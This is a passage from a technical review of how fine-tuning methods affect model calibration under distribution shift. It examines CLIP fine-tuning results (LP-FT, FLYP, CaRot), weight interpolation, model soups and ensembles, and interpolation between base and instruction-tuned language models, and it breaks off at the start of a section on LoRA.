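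Mixup, which did well in He and colleagues' table, helped much less here. In *General Response*, a reply to reviewers of an earlier version of the paper, Oh and colleagues report that adding Mixup to full fine-tuning gave an OOD ECE of 18.1 points and reduced OOD accuracy from 57.5% to 54.0%.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the head

Kumar and colleagues argue that LP-FT helps because it replaces a random starting head with a good one. The CLIP experiment doesn't test this explanation, because full fine-tuning started from the text vectors, which already classify 68% of ImageNet images correctly. Full fine-tuning also trained the encoder for ten epochs, whereas LP-FT trained a randomly initialized head for five epochs with the encoder frozen, then the whole model for five.

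Both methods therefore had a useful head by the time the encoder started to change, but the encoder received half as much training in LP-FT. The shorter training could explain part of LP-FT's lower ECE, since logits tend to grow as training continues. A fair test would train the encoder equally in both methods and vary only the head.

The evidence that the amount of training matters is mixed. In *General Response*, Oh and colleagues also used a smaller, unbalanced version of ImageNet with 116,000 training images, less than a tenth of the full set. After this training, FLYP had an OOD ECE of 9.3 points, about half its value on full ImageNet. Full fine-tuning had an OOD ECE of 22.7 points, slightly higher than on full ImageNet. The class imbalance could also have affected either result.

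The LP-FT figures also changed between versions. In the reply to reviewers, LP-FT on the same backbone had an ECE of 6.95 points on ID data and 19.35 on OOD data, instead of 5.05 and 14.68. By the reply's figures, LP-FT was worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP even on ImageNet, and slightly worse than FLYP under shift. The final paper appears to include results from both models, because it gives LP-FT's ImageNet accuracy as 82.47% in one table and 82.17%, the value in the reply, in another. LP-FT's OOD ECE was well above the zero-shot level in both versions, but its advantage over full fine-tuning was 7 points in one and less than 3 in the other.

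### Two other backbones

Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison, without Lipsum-FT, on a smaller CLIP model (ResNet-50) and a larger one (ViT-L/14). These are the OOD results:

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 ECE | ViT-L/14 accuracy (%) | ViT-L/14 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 42.5 | 9.55 | 70.9 | 7.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.0 | 28.04 | 66.0 or 64.1 | 20.36 or 25.21 |
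| LP-FT | 41.6 | 32.74 | 64.1 or 66.0 | 25.21 or 20.36 |
| FLYP | 42.7 | 21.27 | 71.4 | 14.70 |
| CaRot | 42.7 | 17.14 | 74.1 | 7.37 |

On ResNet-50, LP-FT was worse calibrated than full fine-tuning by almost 5 points. On ViT-L/14, it is unclear which method was worse, because the main text gives LP-FT the higher ECE while the appendix has the same numbers with the two methods swapped. The published version still contains this contradiction. The reply to reviewers matches the main text, but the main text may have taken its numbers from that reply, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

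LP-FT therefore had better OOD calibration than full fine-tuning on one backbone and worse on another, and the comparison on the third is unresolved. Both methods failed the strict test on all three backbones. On ViT-L/14, both also lost at least 5 points of OOD accuracy compared with zero-shot CLIP.

CaRot came within 0.3 points of zero-shot calibration on ViT-L/14 while gaining 3 points of accuracy. On ResNet-50 it nearly doubled the zero-shot ECE and gained almost no accuracy. (The appendix gives the ResNet-50 version of CaRot an identical ECE of 34.35 on ImageNet-A and Sketch. If both were correct, the average would be 21.1 instead of 17.1. The Sketch figure is probably a copying error, because the reply to reviewers gives an average of 17.9.)

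### A bound on OOD calibration error

Oh and colleagues designed CaRot around an upper bound on OOD calibration error. They consider two classes and a model $h(x)$ that outputs the probability of one of them. Let $h_0$ be a calibrated predictor, and let $\varepsilon(h)$ be the average of $(h(x) - h_0(x))^2$. With high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}})} + \Delta + r_N$$

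The first term on the right is the calibration error on ID data. In the second, $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}})$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix on ID data, after rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. $\Delta$ is the lowest total error a single predictor can reach on both distributions, and $r_N$ shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows.

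The second term measures redundancy among the features. If a model has two features with correlation $\rho \ge 0$ on ID data, the smallest singular value is $1 - \rho$. The term is therefore 2 if the features are uncorrelated and $2/0.1 = 20$ if $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the features carry nearly the same information, so a model can rely on either without any visible difference on ID data. Under shift the correlation may weaken, and the model's predictions then depend on which feature it uses.

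The left-hand side can never exceed 1, because it averages squared differences between probabilities, so a bound of 2 does not restrict the calibration error of any model. The bound gets looser with more features. Every rescaled feature has variance 1, so the smallest singular value is at most 1 and the second term is at least $d$. For the 512 features of CLIP ViT-B/16, the bound is at least 512. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it seems "quite loose".

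The bound also needs restrictive assumptions:

- The model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. A linear head satisfies this for logits, but the softmax breaks it for probabilities.
- Each feature has the same distribution on ID and OOD data, so only the relations between features change.
- Every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. Oh and colleagues argue that this becomes more realistic as networks get wider.
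- The OOD calibration error is larger than the ID one.

(The proof also applies the triangle inequality to squared differences, where it can fail. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but going through 0.5 gives only 0.25 + 0.25.)

The quantities in the bound could still be useful, even though the bound guarantees nothing. Oh and colleagues tested this on 111 small networks trained on simulated data and found that a score combining ID calibration error with the singular-value term correlated strongly with OOD calibration error. The best networks without either regulariser had an average OOD ECE of 24.8 points. The orthogonality constraint lowered this to 17.8, self-distillation to 17.2, and both together to 16.0.

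However, the simulation doesn't quite match the theorem. Its shift changes the means of 400 of the 1,000 inputs, although the theorem requires each variable to keep its distribution. The reported smallest singular values range from 2.1 to 6.6, so they can't come from the rescaled covariance matrix, whose smallest singular value is at most 1.

### Which part of CaRot works

CaRot minimises the sum of three terms:

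$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.2\,\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2 + 1.5\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term, the orthogonality constraint, pushes the columns of the image encoder's last layer $W$ towards being orthogonal, which should make the features less redundant and raise the smallest singular value. The third term trains the model to match the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the model's own.

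The teacher starts as zero-shot CLIP. Every 500 steps, the training code replaces its weights $\psi$ with $0.9\,\psi + 0.1\,\theta$, where $\theta$ are the current weights of the model being trained (the momentum is lower at the start). After 25,000 steps (50 updates), the original weights contribute at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the average. The teacher therefore keeps the model's predictions close to those of zero-shot CLIP early in training, but later mainly to those of recent versions of the model itself.

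The teacher's predictions serve as soft targets that depend on the input. A dog is easier to recognise in a batch of aeroplanes and cars than in a batch of wolves and cats. The teacher's predictions will usually be less confident in the harder batch, so the model learns to make less confident predictions there too.

Oh and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with each combination of components:

| Loss | Addition | ID ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
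|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 8.84 | 57.5 | 21.86 |
| | Orthogonality | 8.74 | 59.1 | 20.51 |
| | Self-distillation | 6.01 | 60.7 | 16.98 |
| | Both | 6.34 | 60.1 | 17.62 |
| Contrastive | None | 6.35 | 59.4 | 18.36 |
| | Orthogonality | 6.51 | 59.5 | 18.03 |
| | Self-distillation | 5.23 | 62.3 | 7.72 |
| | Both (CaRot) | 4.70 | 62.6 | 7.91 |

Most of the gain comes from self-distillation. Switching from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss lowered OOD ECE by 3.5 points, and adding self-distillation lowered it by another 10.6. With cross-entropy, self-distillation lowered it by only 4.9 points, so it works much better with the contrastive loss.

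The orthogonality constraint had little effect on calibration. Adding it to contrastive training with self-distillation raised OOD ECE by 0.2 points. Oh and colleagues also tried directly penalising low values of the smallest singular value, which gave an OOD ECE of 7.70 points, compared with 7.72 with neither constraint. In the simulation, however, the orthogonality constraint had helped about as much as self-distillation.

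ID calibration doesn't explain the result either. When Oh and colleagues replaced self-distillation with ordinary label smoothing, ID ECE barely changed (from 4.70 to 4.75 points), but OOD ECE rose from 7.9 to 12.6.

An earlier version of the CaRot paper also suggests that the method's success is weak evidence for the singular-value bound. In that version, Oh and colleagues combined contrastive training with self-distillation but had no orthogonality constraint. They motivated the method with a different bound, based on a measure of distance between the ID and OOD data. This earlier method had an OOD ECE of about 9.2 points, half of FLYP's.

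Raising the distillation weight from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered average OOD ECE from 10.0 to 7.8 points but raised ID ECE from 3.9 to 6.3. Among the shifted datasets, ECE fell from 16.4 to 10.3 on ImageNet-A but rose from 4.1 to 7.9 on ImageNet-R. This pattern would be expected if stronger distillation simply lowered confidence on all of these datasets. Oh and colleagues chose the weight without using OOD data.

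### Is zero-shot CLIP well calibrated?

The strict test is hard to pass only if the pretrained model is well calibrated, and not every CLIP-like model is. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. OpenAI's models were well calibrated. Calibration varied among models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and those trained on its 80-million-image subset were worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers.

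The same researchers extended the study to 84 zero-shot models, including newer ones, in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024). These are zero-shot ECEs for models of two sizes, averaged over several ImageNet test sets and rounded to whole points:

| Model or pretraining data | ECE, base size | ECE, large size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 5 | 6 |
| LAION, 400 million images | 13 | 17 |
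| LAION, 2 billion images | 13 | 11 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 9 | 9 |
| DFN, 2 billion images | 12 | 7 |
| SigLIP | 8 | 7 |
| ViTamin | 37 | 21 |

MetaCLIP and DFN use filtered training data, SigLIP uses a different contrastive loss, and ViTamin has a different image encoder. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better calibration. The large ViTamin model was the most accurate in the table, at 79%, but had an ECE of 21 points. A fine-tuning method could leave ViTamin with an ECE of 20 points and pass the strict test, though the same result would be a clear failure for OpenAI's CLIP.

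Much of the miscalibration in zero-shot CLIP models seems to come from the scale of their logits. Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images, and the same temperature also improved the models' calibration on shifted data. The rescaled zero-shot models were better calibrated than other classifiers of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned CLIP models.

The two versions of the study contradict each other on how fine-tuning affects calibration. In the original, Tu and colleagues write that fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have higher accuracy and "lower calibration error", but in the extension they write that calibration error increased on all test sets. The original wording is probably a slip, because it appears under a heading that describes a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, and there would be no trade-off if both improved. In the same paragraph,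 they add that some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions, which would hardly need saying if that were the general pattern. If it is a slip, Tu and colleagues agree with Oh and colleagues that fine-tuning usually makes CLIP's calibration worse.

The extension also compares fine-tuning methods, but only on four of OpenAI's CLIP models, so the figures for SigLIP, ViTamin and the others cover only their calibration before fine-tuning. FLYP clearly increased calibration error, while LP-FT and weight interpolation increased it slightly. Oh and colleagues also found higher calibration error with FLYP than with LP-FT on ViT-B/16, but on ResNet-50 they found LP-FT far worse.

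Methods that train very few parameters did better. CoOp and PromptSRC, which learn input vectors for the encoders instead of changing their weights, kept CLIP well calibrated in Tu and colleagues' comparison. In their reply to reviewers, Oh and colleagues tested a similar method, MaPLe, with 16 training images per class. ID ECE fell from 6.0 to 5.1 points, but average ECE on four shifts rose from 7.1 to 9.7. LP-FT showed the same pattern with a much larger rise. Part of the difference may come from MaPLe's small training set, since full fine-tuning used all of ImageNet.

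The zero-shot standard also depends on how the developer words the captions. Tu and colleagues tried seven sets of captions on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, from a single template to descriptions written by GPT-4. The ECE ranged from 5 to 7 points with the same model weights. CaRot missed the zero-shot average by only 0.55 points on this backbone, so whether it passes the strict test could depend on the captions.

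## Averaging fine-tuned and pretrained weights

Full fine-tuning and LP-FT both left CLIP worse calibrated on shifted images than it was before. Weight interpolation is an attempt to repair this after fine-tuning by moving the weights part of the way back towards their pretrained values. Wortsman and colleagues use the formula $\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one.

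### Why two networks can be averaged at all

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of $x$ as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, using hidden weights of 1 and −1. A second network with hidden weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function, because only the order of the units differs. But their average has hidden weights of 0 and 0, so it outputs 0 for every input.

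Networks trained from different random starting points differ in the order of their units, among other ways. *BUMP* (2026) therefore reorders the units of separately trained image networks to match before interpolating between the networks' weights. Interpolated networks close to either original were slightly more accurate than the originals. Without the reordering, this gain mostly disappeared.

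A fine-tuned network's units don't need reordering before averaging, because the network started as the pretrained one and its units have mostly kept their roles. *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a study of object detectors, relies on earlier work showing that fine-tuning stays within one basin of the loss, with no barrier of high loss between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues found the same kind of path between CLIP's pretrained and fine-tuned weights. On ImageNet and five shifted datasets, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least the weighted average of the two endpoints' accuracies, and at some values it was higher than both. They describe the exact shape of the loss along this path as an open question.

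A path of high accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration, though.

Networks with batch normalisation store running averages of their activations alongside the trained weights, and code that averages only the weights can get a weaker result than the method allows. In the detector study, interpolating these stored statistics recovered more of the lost performance on one dataset than interpolating the weights did.

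### Choosing α without shifted data

Wortsman and colleagues report accuracy for 21 values of $\alpha$. These are some of the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 after full fine-tuning, in percent:

| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 49.8 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 54.6 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 53.8 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 52.2 |
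| 0.70 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 47.4 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 36.7 |

ImageNet accuracy peaks at an $\alpha$ between 0.65 and 0.75, but average accuracy under shift peaks at 0.40. A developer who chooses $\alpha$ by ImageNet accuracy alone would lose 2 to 4 points under shift. The default of 0.5 is a good compromise here, within a point of the best accuracy on both. The best $\alpha$ also depends on the shift. It is high for ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and low for the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.

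Sometimes ID accuracy doesn't help in choosing $\alpha$. For BASIC-L, a larger model also pretrained on captioned images, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.8% or 87.9% for every $\alpha$ from 0.35 to 0.85, while accuracy under shift fell from 84.4% to 79.6%. The default $\alpha$ of 0.5 can also be a poor choice when fine-tuning has greatly reduced accuracy under shift. On a test with video frames, the zero-shot model got 95.8% right and a fine-tuned linear classifier got 66.5%. Averaging them at the default gave 89.7%, 6 points below the zero-shot model.

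All of these figures are accuracies, and the best $\alpha$ for calibration could be different. Zero-shot CLIP had a much lower OOD ECE than the fully fine-tuned model, so the best $\alpha$ for calibration is probably closer to 0 than the best $\alpha$ for accuracy. ID calibration error isn't a reliable way to choose it either, because the fine-tuned model may be well calibrated on ID data and overconfident elsewhere.

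### What averaging does to confidence

If fine-tuning changes only the head, the effect on the logits is exact. With fixed features $\phi(x)$ and heads $V_0$ and $V_1$,

$$\big((1-\alpha)V_0 + \alpha V_1\big)\,\phi(x) = (1-\alpha)\,V_0\,\phi(x) + \alpha\,V_1\,\phi(x)$$

so averaging the heads is the same as averaging the logits of two separate models. This differs from averaging their probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the zero-shot model prefers the first by a margin of 0.5, which gives 62% confidence. The fine-tuned model prefers it by 4, which gives 98%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the margin is 2.25 and the confidence 90%, while the average of the two probabilities is only 80%.

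The outcome depends on how far the models agree. In each row below, the fine-tuned model has a margin of 4 and is 98% confident:

| Zero-shot margin | Averaged margin | Confidence from averaged logits | Confidence from averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 90% | 80% |
| −2 | 1 | 73% | 55% |

Averaging hardly changes confidence when the models agree, but lowers it sharply when they prefer different classes, because the margins partly cancel. Temperature scaling would instead lower the fine-tuned model's 98% confidence by the same amount in all three rows. If the models disagree mostly on inputs that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, averaging lowers confidence where it is too high and hardly changes it elsewhere.

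Wortsman and colleagues checked some of this on CLIP with a fine-tuned linear classifier. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models' predictions were diverse on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets. The fine-tuned classifier had larger margins on ImageNet, but the zero-shot model had larger margins under shift. When the two disagreed on shifted images, the averaged model therefore usually made the same prediction as the zero-shot model (ImageNetV2 was the exception), which is good for accuracy. Because the zero-shot model didn't pull every margin down, any fall in confidence under shift in this experiment had to come mainly from disagreement between the two models. A fully fine-tuned network may behave differently.

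With frozen features, the averaged model's NLL on any test set, shifted or not, is at most the weighted average of the two endpoints' NLLs. This holds because the loss on each example is a convex function of the logits, and the logits change linearly with $\alpha$. In the example with margins of 0.5 and 4, the losses are 0.47 and 0.02 if the first class is correct, which average to 0.25, and the averaged model's loss is 0.10. If the second class is correct, the losses average to 2.50 and the averaged model's loss is 2.35. The averaged model's ECE, however, can be higher than both endpoints' ECEs, for instance if averaging makes a model more accurate without making it more confident.

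In a deep network, all of this holds only approximately, because the logits aren't linear in the weights. The two-layer linear network used earlier to explain feature distortion shows how averaging weights differs from averaging outputs. During fine-tuning, its head went from 0.5 to 1.29 and its first feature weight from 1 to 1.55, so its output at the training point rose from 0.5 to 2. The average of the outputs is 1.25. Averaging the weights gives $0.895 \times 1.275 = 1.14$, which is lower because both weights grew and averaging halves each increase before the weights are multiplied. At the test point, where only the head had changed, the two kinds of averaging give the same result.

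Wortsman and colleagues prove that they agree for any network whose output changes linearly along the path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. Writing $\Delta$ for $\theta_1 - \theta_0$,

$$f(\theta_0 + \alpha\Delta) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top \Delta = (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(\theta_1)$$

Averaging the weights should approximate averaging the outputs well after light fine-tuning, and less well after a long run with a high learning rate. In the CLIP experiments, averaging all the weights and averaging the outputs gave different accuracies, though both improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift.

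### ECE after interpolation on ImageNet

Oh and colleagues measured calibration after interpolation, using the CLIP ViT-B/16 models from their main comparison. For each fine-tuning method, they chose $\alpha$ by ECE on ImageNet.

| Method | OOD accuracy (%), before → after | ID ECE, before → after | OOD ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.39 | 5.70 | 7.36 |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.50 → 62.36 | 8.84 → 7.14 | 21.86 → 12.09 |
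| LP-FT | 59.92 → 61.63 | 5.05 → 5.10 | 14.68 → 13.95 |
| FLYP | 59.40 → 63.42 | 6.35 → 7.73 | 18.36 → 15.30 |
| CaRot | 62.55 → 63.81 | 4.70 → 4.27 | 7.91 → 7.91 |

Interpolation nearly halved the OOD ECE of full fine-tuning, although the gain of almost 5 points in OOD accuracy could account for about half of that reduction. ECE fell from 30.0 to 15.1 points on ImageNet-A, from 25.4 to 13.9 on Sketch and from 27.5 to 15.3 on ObjectNet. Accuracy on ImageNet, the ID data, also rose slightly, from 81.5% to 82.0%.

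Interpolation improved LP-FT by only 0.7 points on average and by no more than 1.4 on any of the five shifts. LP-FT was much better calibrated under shift than full fine-tuning before interpolation, but slightly worse calibrated afterwards.

After interpolation, full fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP still had average calibration errors well above the zero-shot model's 7.36 points, so they preserve calibration only in the weak sense. CaRot's average was half a point above the zero-shot level with or without interpolation, but it passed the strict test on three of the five shifts with interpolation (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and Sketch) and on two without.

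Fitting a temperature on ImageNet also reduces calibration error and takes little compute. Under shift, it brought the error of full fine-tuning down to 12.59 points, almost as low as interpolation did, and that of LP-FT down to 9.79, which is much lower. Unlike interpolation, it didn't improve accuracy.

The choice of $\alpha$ in this experiment is puzzling because the interpolated FLYP model has a higher ID ECE (7.73 points) than either FLYP (6.35) or zero-shot CLIP (5.70). With full fine-tuning, the chosen average also has a higher ID ECE than the zero-shot model. Searching the whole range from 0 to 1 for the lowest ID ECE would have given a result at least as good as both endpoints. Oh and colleagues must have left out the endpoints or used different images from those in the table. Either way, the chosen values probably aren't the best for OOD calibration.

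That matters for the strict test, because ECE must approach the zero-shot level as $\alpha$ approaches 0. In Wortsman and colleagues' results, an $\alpha$ of 0.10 raised accuracy under shift from 58.1% to 60.8% and ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 72.9%. If ECE stays at or below its zero-shot value for $\alpha$ up to 0.10, averaging with a small $\alpha$ would pass the strict test and still improve accuracy. Checking this would require plotting OOD ECE against $\alpha$, but Oh and colleagues' tables give only one point per method.

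### Why LP-FT may have gained so little

No experiment explains the small gain for LP-FT, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that the rule for choosing $\alpha$ left the LP-FT model nearly unchanged. LP-FT was already well calibrated on ImageNet, so moving towards the zero-shot weights could do little to lower its ID ECE. Full fine-tuning was overconfident on ImageNet as well, which would have favoured a larger move towards those weights. If so, LP-FT would gain more with a smaller $\alpha$, but the ID data would not show this.

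The starting head may matter too. Full fine-tuning began from CLIP's text vectors, so the zero-shot head and the fine-tuned head are the start and end of the same training run. LP-FT began with a random head and trained it separately. If the probed head ended up with larger weights than the text vectors, it would contribute most of the averaged logits. The head can't fully explain LP-FT's smaller gain, though, because FLYP uses no separate head and also gained much less than full fine-tuning.

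Or LP-FT may have changed the encoder less, since it trained the encoder for five epochs instead of ten. Its predictions would then disagree with zero-shot CLIP's less often, and fewer margins would cancel.

The final paper also seems to mix results from two LP-FT models, which may explain the small gain under shift. If Oh and colleagues interpolated the model from their reply to reviewers, which had an OOD ECE of 19.35 points, the true gain was 5.4 points, not 0.7. ID ECE would also have fallen, from 6.95 points to 5.10, instead of rising slightly as the table shows.

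Most of these explanations would be easy to tell apart by running LP-FT from both a random head and the text vectors, then evaluating each model as $\alpha$ varies in steps of 0.1.

### Soups, moving averages and output ensembles

A different method averages several fine-tuned models with one another. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with different training settings and averaged their weights. Their "greedy" soup starts with the most accurate model and adds another only if accuracy on held-out ImageNet images doesn't fall.

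| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |

A soup runs as fast as one model, whereas an ensemble has to run every member. But there is less reason to expect a soup to correct overconfidence. None of its ingredients is the zero-shot model, and all of them were trained on the same ImageNet labels with a loss that favors large logits. If every ingredient has a logit margin of about 4 on a sketch, the soup's margin is also roughly 4, which still gives about 98% confidence.

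An ensemble that averages probabilities has an advantage here. With two classes and equal weights for two models, averaged probabilities never give more confidence than averaged logits, and they give much less when the models disagree, as in the table of margins above. A soup approximates averaged logits. It can therefore match an ensemble's accuracy and still be more confident than an ensemble of probabilities. (The ensembles in *Model soups* average logits, so the accuracies above don't test this.)

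Moving averages of the weights, like the one that serves as CaRot's teacher, can be closer to interpolation than soups are. If the average starts at the pretrained weights and keeps a share $\beta$ of its old value at each step, the pretrained weights' share after $T$ steps is $\beta^T$. After 25,000 steps, they make up 8% of the average if $\beta$ is 0.9999 and 78% if it is 0.99999. Wortsman and colleagues show that this is the same as averaging only the weights reached during training, then interpolating between the pretrained weights and that average with $\alpha = 1 - \beta^T$. In their tests, varying $\beta$ traced the same curve of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under distribution shift as varying $\alpha$. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate gave worse combinations of the two accuracies. Interpolation is more convenient than a moving average because $\alpha$ can be changed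 after training.

Output ensembles keep the two models separate and average their predictions. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model, which was more accurate on ID data, with a "robust" one, which was more accurate under shift. They gave each model a temperature that made its average confidence match its accuracy on ID data, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Across eleven shifts, the ensemble's average accuracy was 90.3% on ID data and 74.5% on OOD data, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the standard model and 86.8% and 72.3% for the robust one.

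The temperatures matter because an overconfident model can dominate the combination. Suppose the standard model, when calibrated, has a margin of 1 for one class, and the robust model has a margin of 2 for the other. The combination should then predict the robust model's class. But if training has inflated the standard model's logits threefold, its margin is 3 and the combination predicts its class instead. The same problem can arise when averaging weights. Wortsman and colleagues adjusted the logit scale of one zero-shot model, ALIGN, before interpolating. But they didn't find this necessary in general, since uncalibrated output ensembles also improved the accuracy trade-off for CLIP.

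Calibrating the members doesn't calibrate the ensemble. On ID data, temperature scaling set the members' average confidences to about 88.7% and 86.8%. The ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the mean of these, about 87.8%, but its accuracy is 90.3%, so it is underconfident by at least 2.5 points. Averaging could help under shift by offsetting part of any overconfidence, since Kumar and colleagues note that the members are usually still badly miscalibrated on OOD data after ID calibration. But they aimed for accuracy, and good OOD accuracy isn't evidence that the ensemble's OOD confidence is right.

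### Language models between base and instruction-tuned weights

The most detailed measurements of ECE along an interpolation path come from language models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between pretrained models and the instruction-tuned versions released by their developers. They mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line, but plain averaging gave almost identical results. These are their figures for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten answer options:

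| α | Gemma 3 12B accuracy (%) | Gemma 3 12B ECE | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 2.4 | 32.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 17.3 | 35.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 36.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 37.7 | 6.4 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 53.3 | 37.7 | 19.1 |

Gemma's ECE rises almost in a straight line as the weights move towards the instruction-tuned model, and even $\alpha = 0.1$ fails the strict test. Llama, by contrast, passes at every value shown from 0.1 to 0.7, with up to 5 points more accuracy than the pretrained model and a slightly lower ECE. This result doesn't hold for every kind of question. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, the averaged Llama model at $\alpha = 0.7$ had an ECE of 5.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the pretrained model.

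In the Llama column, ECE triples between 0.9 and 1, which looks odd because it changes by a point or less at each earlier step in the table. The share of formatting and length instructions that the model followed correctly also rises sharply, from 39% to 73%. The model may change abruptly near the end of the path, but the jumps could also come from a difference in how the evaluation prompted merged and original models. Such a difference would make interpolation look better than it is.

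Averaging also loses much of the benefit of instruction tuning. At $\alpha = 0.5$, Gemma 3 12B followed 48% of instructions, down from 77%. Its score on a test of avoiding toxic text fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so even a small step back towards the pretrained weights can undo some of the safety training.

Hu and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to inflated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instruction tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that interpolation moves the weights from a sharp minimum of the loss towards a flatter region, but offer no formal theory. Moving the weights further from the pretrained model was clearly harmful. At $\alpha = 2$, Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 11.6% and its ECE was 67.2 points.

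Interpolation moves a model's calibration towards that of its pretrained version, which isn't always an improvement. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 models on their own correct solutions to maths problems, then merged them with the originals. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

| Model | Original ECE | After training | After merging |
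|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.6 | 17.9 | 19.0 |

In all three cases, the merged model's ECE lies between those of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Merging therefore improved calibration for the two smaller models, which fine-tuning had made worse, and worsened it for the 8B model, which fine-tuning had improved. For the 4B model, merging reversed less than a fifth of the increase in ECE. These results are all in-distribution, since the models were trained and tested on the same maths benchmark.

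Hu and colleagues also don't compare an ID test set with a shifted version of the same task, because instruction tuning covers many tasks at once. *BUMP* plots ECE against the interpolation coefficient, but for pairs of separately trained image networks, with the endpoints' predictions mixed in. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one task, interpolated its weights, and measured ECE on both ID and shifted data, but no study seems to have done the same for a language model.

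## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning on language models

LoRA restricts how the weights can change during fine-tuning, whereas weight interpolation moves them back towards their pretrained values afterwards. He et al. found that LoRA gave RoBERTa a lower calibration error than full fine-tuning on all three shifted datasets, but it also fitted the tasks less closely. The benefit could therefore come from the low-rank restriction itself or from less complete training.

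### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Take a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA keeps $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The developer chooses the rank $r$, often between 8 and 64, and the constant $\alpha$, which scales the correction.

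A 4096 × 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted matrix is initially identical to the pretrained one. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

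$$\nabla_B L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top G$$

Because $B$ is zero, the first step changes only $B$. $A$ starts to change at the second step.

The rank limits how many directions the update can use, but not how large it can be. Suppose a two-class head reads the output of the adapted matrix directly, so the logit margin is $v^\top W x$, where $v$ is the difference between the head's two rows. Now consider the update

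$$\Delta W = (s-1)\,\frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, W_0$$

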